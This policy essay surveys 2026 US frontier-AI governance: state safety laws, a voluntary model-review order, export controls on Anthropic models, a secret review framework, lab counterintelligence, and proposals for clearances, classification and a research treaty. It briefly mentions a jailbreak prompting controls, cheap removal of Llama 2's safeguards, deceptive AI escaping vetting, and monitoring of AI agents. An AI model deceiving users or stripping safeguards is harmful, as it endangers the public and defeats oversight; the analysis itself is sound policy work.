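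Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and until then state officials will rely heavily on what the companies and their whistleblowers tell them.

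These laws cover safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. A company does not have to vet its researchers or get a licence before it trains or releases a model. California comes closest to a security rule by requiring the published framework to cover how the company protects the weights of unreleased models, but the company chooses the protections. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The company has to report a theft of weights as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the state might never learn that a spy had copied a model.

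The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company covered by the main duties, although a company could face several fines at once. The laws are much stronger on openness. Anyone can read what the laws require, and the state has to prove a violation to a judge. But companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security.

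### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together.

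The 30-day period therefore ends with the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Unlike a laboratory checking which radioactive sources need a licence, a company cannot look up the threshold, so it may have to ask whether its model qualifies.

Under section 3(c) of the president's order, nothing in that section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models, so a company can refuse to take part. If a company joins and officials treat it unfairly, it cannot rely on the order to sue, because another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim a legal right against the government.

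According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal computers would create a target for attackers. Companies have some reason to worry about this, since the government's vetting files were stolen in 2015.

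### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that the company had released for general use three days earlier. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, he ordered Anthropic to suspend access "by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States.

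The letter applied the logic of the deemed export rule to a mass-market product. A chip company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer usually knows the engineer's nationality. Anthropic had no quick way to check the nationality of everyone using Fable, and it shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

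Officials gave national security as the reason. They had disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to the Trump administration, says officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. On 26 June, the department cited progress on safeguards and let Anthropic supply selected partners and their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

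Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that the government was mainly punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of AI. The department's reasons for lifting the controls fit the official account better, because a government intent on punishing the company would have had little reason to lift them within three weeks. But officials could have had both motives, and outsiders can't tell how serious the danger was without the full evidence about the jailbreak.

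Export controls are a form of regulation, because they rest on a statute and people who break them can go to prison. But they are much harder to challenge than most licensing decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the usual requirement for public comment and from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department and can probably still bring a constitutional claim in court.

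Anthropic agreed in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its statement, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), said this should happen through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but no statute established such a process.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post. The company also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm.

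The government approved a wider launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. Google said on 21 July that it had also given officials early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini 2026, *Fortune*).

The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks and no official publicly ordered it, so OpenAI has almost nothing to challenge in court unless it could prove coercion. A competitor had just lost two products overnight, which may have been enough to persuade OpenAI to accept the delay without any threat.

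### The framework that the government won't publish

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then presented the framework to selected companies and decided not to publish it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know its details.

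Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The models must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions. Models with published weights are exempt, even though nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

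Under the leaked terms, the model would also be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whether this means the company's employees or the government's. The executive order attaches conditions about insider risk to the government's access, which suggests that the limits are at least partly meant to stop officials from leaking or stealing a company's model. If the limits also apply to the developer's researchers, they would be the closest the federal review comes to a rule about who may work on a model.

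Semafor, a news site, reported industry concern that companies outside the meetings might not join the framework because they knew too little about its terms. It also reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the framework.

In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to ask for the framework's text, participants and legal basis. It sued at the start of September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The government produced 132 pages that month, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

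On 30 October, officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found on the group's main questions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account by a small news site, describes the list they supplied:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record that officials identified as covering the legal authority for the review.
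- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The government gave several reasons, including commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. For the framework and the messages about partners, it also cited the exemption for properly classified information. Classification normally protects the government's own plans and discoveries, but here it appears to protect terms the government offers to private companies. If the whole framework is classified, company staff would ordinarily need clearances to read it, so perhaps officials classified only parts of it or briefed the companies on an unclassified version.

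Keeping the tests secret makes some sense. A published test might show foreign intelligence services which hacking skills worry the NSA most, and companies could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons don't explain why a company needs an invitation to the White House to read the review's deadlines or find out how to object to a decision.

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold, but notes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

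### The NSA and unreleased models

The NSA has a larger role in the reviews than the executive order alone suggests. In August, its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

In his Axios article of 6 December, VandeHei compared the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models, which occasionally delays their release, to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models that the administration had rejected or pulled back, or explain what a rejection involved. Officials might have forbidden a release, or sent a model back for better safeguards and approved it a month later. He attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the NSA may have given technical advice while others made the decisions. It is also unclear whether he was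 counting Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, which were already public knowledge.

He thought the secret reviews were sensible, partly because he believed the NSA was the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the best models for dangerous abilities. That is a good reason to involve the agency, but it doesn't settle whether officials should give a company written reasons when they reject its model. Moynihan complained that the public cannot know the extent of secret regulation, and here most AI companies may not know it either.

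### Is this licensing in practice?

Within weeks of the June order, commentators of different politics concluded that the government was in effect licensing AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought the delay to GPT-5.6 showed that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

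The fullest version of this argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models and decide who gets them early and when the public can have them. Officials could favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested, and nobody outside would know.

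Conner (2026) returned to the argument in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. By then the framework had been finished for more than two months, but outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

The June export controls are legally easier to reconcile with the order's promise not to require licences than Conner suggests. He regards them as a stark contradiction of that promise, but Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading that section as authority for a licensing system. It does not stop them from using powers they already had, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable under export law while the White House truthfully maintained that the review was voluntary.

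The review is not strictly a licence either, because OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But it would have risked a letter like Anthropic's, which would have made it illegal to keep serving foreign customers. For the few companies with the best closed models, that is close enough to a licensing system to justify Conner's label, at least in the summer of 2026. The label fits developers of open models much less well, because the framework does not cover them.

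A real licensing system would also give companies published criteria and a way to challenge a refusal in court. Conner wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, usually opposes heavy AI regulation. He told Semafor that the secret system looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

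The administration still describes its policy as cooperation. On 29 September, the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". The companies are therefore subject to public promises that they largely enforce themselves, and to a review whose rules outsiders cannot read.

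### Which AI staff hold clearances

AI companies need cleared staff mainly for government work. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to the national laboratories, it said that researchers with clearances would advise on the safety of using them in nuclear security. In February 2026 it signed a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, and said that cleared engineers and safety researchers would be involved. Employees who train the company's next commercial model don't need clearances, even though that model may be more powerful than the one the department is using.

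Anthropic has found a way to do some sensitive work with uncleared staff. It wanted to stop its Claude models from helping people build nuclear weapons, but deciding whether an answer gives away a bomb secret requires knowing the secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after American warheads, tested the models. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company's technical staff could see it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

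Classified contracts also give the government leverage over a company's other business. After Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. It had a formal decision to challenge, whereas OpenAI did not in the case of GPT-5.6.

### How the companies guard against spies

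Most of the people who could steal a frontier model answer to company security teams, which are growing quickly. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
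| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. The hiring numbers show how seriously the companies take the threat, but they don't measure whether the new staff catch anyone.

Many recruits come from the agencies that run the clearance system or depend on it. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. The company told the *Financial Times* that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider threats. In its filing for a stock market listing, it warned investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states might pressure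 employees.

The companies are also restricting access to parts of their buildings. OpenAI has turnstiles and screened-off areas, and Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building closed to other employees, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These are private versions of the need-to-know rule, and a company can change them quickly and without outside approval.

But companies can't copy the whole clearance system. They can't search the FBI's files or the intelligence agencies' databases as a government investigator can. Federal law also bars most employers from favoring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents when hiring, unless another law or a government contract requires it. An AI company that chose on its own to hire only US citizens could be sued.

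A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum is addressed to agencies, so a company with weak security would not be violating it.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi citizen, and charged him with hiding the device. According to the court filing, as reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting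 Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. He has not been convicted, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that some employees had been warning about weak security since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their jobs. The volume of code may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

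In August, two months before the arrest, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security. But competition makes it harder to prioritize security. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

A clearance rule would almost certainly have kept this engineer out, because he was not an American citizen. It would also have kept out most of his foreign colleagues, whom nobody has accused of anything. Limiting each employee to the files their work requires would have made the alleged searches harder without excluding anyone. It would have done less to prevent someone from placing the device behind the conference room television, where a camera filmed a man looking.

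## Could clearances and classification govern AI development?

Security rules could make AI models and research methods harder to steal, but they cannot show whether a model is safe to use. Proposals range from background checks on a few employees to government classification of whole lines of research, and some researchers would go further and ban the research by treaty. Companies could adopt the mildest proposals under existing law. The stronger ones would need new laws, and officials would struggle to enforce them outside the big companies.

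### Vetting the people with the most access

The mildest proposal comes from export law. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, the written procedures that defence contractors and chip makers already use to decide who may see controlled technology. The Commerce Department publishes guidance on what these plans should contain.

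The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm a person could do. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and regular contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous monitoring.

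AI companies would have to adapt the plans in one respect, because an AI model can write out controlled information that was never in a file. Logging who opened a file of controlled designs, as a chip company can, would miss this. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff ask internal models and how the models respond.

California law could make it harder for AI companies to vet applicants. An employer there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the scope of the inquiry and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A company that suspects an applicant of spying would not want to reveal its reasons. Under the president's memorandum of 5 June, federal agencies can help AI companies with vetting, so officials could withhold the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. But an innocent applicant would then have little chance to correct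 a mistake.

Chinese researchers would still face limits. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for sharing munitions-list data with Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data. The company might have to keep Chinese employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, though they could still use most models. According to The Information, officials floated the much stricter idea of barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether before the June executive order. They dropped it after the industry objected.

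The government could also do more of the vetting itself. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, suggest either extending ordinary clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or, without issuing a clearance, running only parts of the investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence. They asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Government vetting came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance.

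### Military-grade security for the riskiest models

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, proposes regulating AI models according to their risk. Low-risk models would remain almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to test them for safety and disclose the results, and the law would protect their weights and new methods. For the riskiest models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff for security clearances, and classify both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

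Arnold was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed making companies publish their safety tests and plans. Publication helps outsiders judge a company's behaviour, but it doesn't stop a foreign agent from copying a model's weights. The same objection applies to California's disclosure rules.

The weak point in Arnold's plan is deciding which models belong in the top group. The criteria would include a model's ability to plan, to act on its own, and to keep its goals when someone tries to change them. Developers cannot reliably predict these abilities before they train a model, so a company might not discover that its model should be a state secret until hundreds of uncleared employees had worked on it.

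In 2024 the think tank RAND published a scale of five security levels that many later proposals use. The table follows the plain-language account in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research. The times in the table are estimates by Gekker and colleagues.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time an AI company would need |
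|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and random attacks | Most companies are already there |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals, such as ransomware gangs | No estimate |
| 3 | Skilled groups that don't work for a state | About one year |
| 4 | States with moderate resources, or top states with other priorities | Two to three years |
| 5 | Top states that are determined to rob this company | At least five years, with government help |

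Jeffrey's personal guess in early 2024 was that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, and that reaching level 5 might take a third of a company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that did not. AI companies have hired many more security staff since then.

Gekker and colleagues think that private companies could pay for level 4 themselves but would need the government for level 5, because only the government can provide guarded sites with classified protections and full counterintelligence support. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from stricter standards. They disclose this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias.

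Level 5 would apply its strictest rules only to small groups, so not everybody would need a clearance. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. The rules would also cover much more than vetting, because clearances help mainly against the recruitment of insiders, and an agency with a thousand or more spies and hackers could recruit an insider, break into the computers and tamper with the hardware at the same time.

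### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the laboratories

In his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for much wider controls. He expected AI companies to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by the end of the decade, and thought China would steal it.

Aschenbrenner wanted all research staff to have clearances, work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The data centres would be guarded as heavily as the most secure military bases and have no connection to outside networks. The NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses. He argued that only the government could run such a system, partly because only the government can threaten leakers with prison.

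He was even more worried about the theft of research methods than of weights, because a thief who learns the methods can build better models instead of just copying one. He thought companies could protect the methods, since perhaps only dozens of people at each company needed to know the details of any one breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner predicted that, without better security, American companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. By some estimates, Chinese models were about 90 days behind American ones this autumn. This small gap fits his prediction, but it does not show that China stole anything important. Chinese companies have strong researchers, and developers can also learn from published papers or train a model on a rival model's answers. No government has adopted his plan, although American companies have introduced parts of it, such as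 closed-off work areas and stricter vetting.

### Secret research and licensed models

Mark and Scher examine a scheme that would combine classification with licensing. A company would need official approval before training a powerful model, publishing its weights or selling access to it, and would have to show that the model was safe. Their examples are the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. The government could also classify sensitive AI research, as it does nuclear weapons research, even if a private company or a university had done the work. Scientists could publish a classified finding only after officials released it.

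In this scheme, licensing and classification are each meant to make up for something the other can't do. A licensing requirement can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but someone else might learn from a published paper how to build a similar one without a licence. Classification can keep the paper secret, but it isn't a way to find out whether the model is safe.

### A treaty against some AI research

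In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping some AI research altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and monitor training that uses between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

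A limit on computing would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a developer could use 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match a model that would need 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> today. So the treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across scattered small data centres, and better AI chips. Narrower work, such as AI for medical diagnosis, could continue.

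A research ban, unlike secrecy, would also bind people with clearances. A scientist improving AI in a classified government laboratory would be breaking the treaty. Countries would also have to let foreign inspectors interview their researchers and place auditors in their AI companies, which would be hard to accept if they had made the same research a state secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

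### Why Congress would have to act

The government has little power to impose security rules on a company that declines a classified contract. Mark and Scher found no federal agency with authority to classify private AI research or license general-purpose models. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so they expect courts to treat such controls as a major economic question and require clear authorization from Congress.

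The existing statute most likely to support government control of AI development is the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to require reports on large models. It lets the president give defence orders priority, ban the hoarding of scarce materials, and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to help the government obtain supplies, and that a court would probably not let officials use it to keep research secret or a model off the market. It would also be hard to argue that model weights are scarce, because anyone who has a copy can make more. Nobody had challenged the reporting rule in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

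A new statute would solve the problem of authority, but an order classifying a private scientist's AI research would still have to pass the constitutional test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to the destructive power of nuclear weapons. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, no comparable AI disaster had occurred, and they found no clear precedent for censoring research because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

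The code-breaking discoveries of 2026 give officials a more concrete danger to cite. But the companies behind the discoveries said these posed no immediate threat to the public, and a lawyer for a censored cryptographer would quote that statement in court.

The government could more easily restrict the release of models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, it might uphold a restriction based on a risk that was serious but not imminent. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack.

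A ban on releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons would therefore probably survive a legal challenge more easily than an order classifying a paper about training methods. The ban would still need clear standards and quick access to a court.

The leading companies might not sue over classification. They already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, and the government could offer contracts or help with security in return for their agreement. University researchers and companies that publish their models have much more to lose, so the first lawsuit would probably come from one of them.

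### Small experiments and scattered researchers

Officials can find the largest AI data centres because they fill huge buildings and use a lot of electricity. But many of the experiments that improve AI are small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that developers used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if the law had limited every developer to eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

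Eight H100s would have cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of about $500,000 for 16, and a university department could afford that. Even the draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 without monitoring. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says he knows of no method that could reliably find all the clusters of eight in the world. He estimates that the total computing behind about half of Barnett's innovations was no more than around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight H100s could do that in about a day and a half, on the treaty proposal's assumptions about chip speed.

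Large data centres still matter, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only at large scale. Someone with eight chips might find a promising method but be unable to confirm that it improved a frontier model. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the computing power required has doubled each year. Secret research in small laboratories would therefore be slower than research at OpenAI or Google, but officials could not be confident that it had stopped.

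The number of people who do this research is more encouraging. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 listed contributors to six well-known models, then raised the total to allow for companies that publish no such lists. Scher also estimates that tens of thousands of people could do research relevant to frontier AI.

The American clearance system could absorb 50,000 more people if all of them were eligible, since they would add only about 1 percent to the 4.2 million who could see classified information in 2019. But many AI researchers are foreigners or live abroad, and a clearance office learns only about people whose employers put them forward. To enforce a secrecy law that covered private research, officials would also have to watch academics and hobbyists who had never applied for a clearance.

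AI methods are also easy to leak, since a researcher can often explain the key idea in a short conversation. Clearances reduce this risk but do not remove it. Jack Teixeira, a cleared member of the Air National Guard, shared Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms. Mark and Scher cite his case as a sign that the internet has made secrets much harder to keep.

A ban might work better than these difficulties suggest, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties under a treaty would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Classification would not have the same effect, because cleared researchers could continue their work.

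Scher also lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a research ban, including interviews, auditors inside companies and automated code reviews. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against secret projects. Scher and Barnett's doubts about enforcing a ban are more convincing because both worked on the treaty proposal and want the research restricted, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

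### How many people would lose access?

Nobody publishes the number of foreign citizens at each AI company. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so a citizens-only rule would exclude a smaller share.

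Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, none of whom has a clearance, and the government starts requiring a Top Secret clearance for sensitive work. Every US citizen affected applies on the first day and receives a clearance after 243 days, the average wait that ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. The table shows what would happen if 30 or 50 percent of the staff were foreign citizens. A person-year is one employee's access to the work for one year.

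| Who needs a clearance | Foreign share | People shut out indefinitely | Citizens who wait eight months | Access lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff | 30% | 300 | 700 | 766 person-years |
| All 1,000 staff | 50% | 500 | 500 | 833 person-years |
| 100 people who can reach the weights | 30% | 30 | 70 | 77 person-years |
| 100 people who can reach the weights | 50% | 50 | 50 | 83 person-years |

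In the first row, the 700 citizens each lose about two-thirds of a year, or 466 person-years in total, and the foreign staff lose another 300 person-years. In the second year, the citizens are back at work and the company loses only the foreign staff's 300 person-years. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and someone on a temporary visa has to become a permanent resident first. Many of the foreign staff would presumably leave long before they could apply.

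The loss could be smaller if the government phased in the rule or granted interim clearances. It could be larger if a rush of applications lengthened the wait, and some citizens would be denied clearance or refuse to apply. People with family in China would face harder questions about foreign influence, and by one measure nearly half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there.

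The scope of the rule matters more than the exact share of foreigners. Covering only people with access to the weights would cut the loss by about 90 percent. The government could reduce the loss further by copying the deemed export rules, which treat permanent residents and refugees like citizens.

### Which risks do clearances address?

Clearances reduce the risk that an employee will steal a model or leak a method, which protects the public as well as the company. A thief who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Jeffrey's group removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public, for a few hundred dollars. A company's safeguards against helping terrorists therefore do little once terrorists have a copy of the model.

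Clearances do not prevent a customer from misusing a model the company has chosen to sell, or a model from behaving dangerously by itself. A team of loyal, discreet researchers could build an AI system that deceives its users, and adjudicators applying their 13 guidelines would not find the problem. Finding it requires testing the model, and stopping the model's release requires someone with the authority to do so.

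AI systems are also doing more of the research. Scher wrote in 2026 that people were still important to the process, but that AI might eventually do most or all of it. An AI agent may be able to read more of a company's files than any employee can, but it has no debts or foreign relatives for a clearance investigation to examine. A company can vet an agent only by testing how it behaves, which resembles a reactor inspection more than a clearance investigation.

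The need-to-know rule transfers to AI better than background checks do. A company can limit which files an AI agent may open and record everything the agent does. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance, well above vetting people. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human researchers.

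If AI systems did most of the development work, a company might manage with a small cleared staff, and losing foreign researchers who couldn't get clearances would slow it down less. Theft would also become more serious, because a spy who copied the weights would get the automated researchers as well as the product.

### Outside evaluation and dissent

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out that a model is dangerous, and confidentiality is already a contentious issue at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

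The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared.

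As far as the public knows, the case involved no clearance or classified document, so it shows that a company's own confidentiality rules can cause such a dispute. If the information had been classified, METR's staff would have needed clearances and a need to know before Korbak could discuss it with them. Sharing it with uncleared people might have been a crime. A researcher who lost a clearance over such a conversation could also lose the chance to do similar work at other companies, and a court would be unlikely to reconsider the decision.

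A government system could protect employees better in some ways. Federal employees and contractors can take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, and contractors' staff can ask for a hearing if they lose their clearances. The researchers OpenAI fired had no automatic right to either. But an official complaint helps only if the people who receive it understand AI and are willing to act.

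Secrecy can also mislead the government itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that secrecy contributed to Cold War scares about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", in which Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Few outsiders could see the evidence and point out the mistake. Officials could likewise wrongly believe that China was about to overtake American AI, and might cut safety tests to save time.

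### How supporters answer these objections

Supporters accept that security would slow research, but argue that theft would do the country more harm. Aschenbrenner argued that the country would be much better off if security measures slowed American research by 10 percent and kept all of it from China than if research ran at full speed and China got everything. But each company, he said, would prefer to avoid the delay if its competitors could. He also thought companies should tighten security gradually, because a sudden crackdown later would be far more disruptive.

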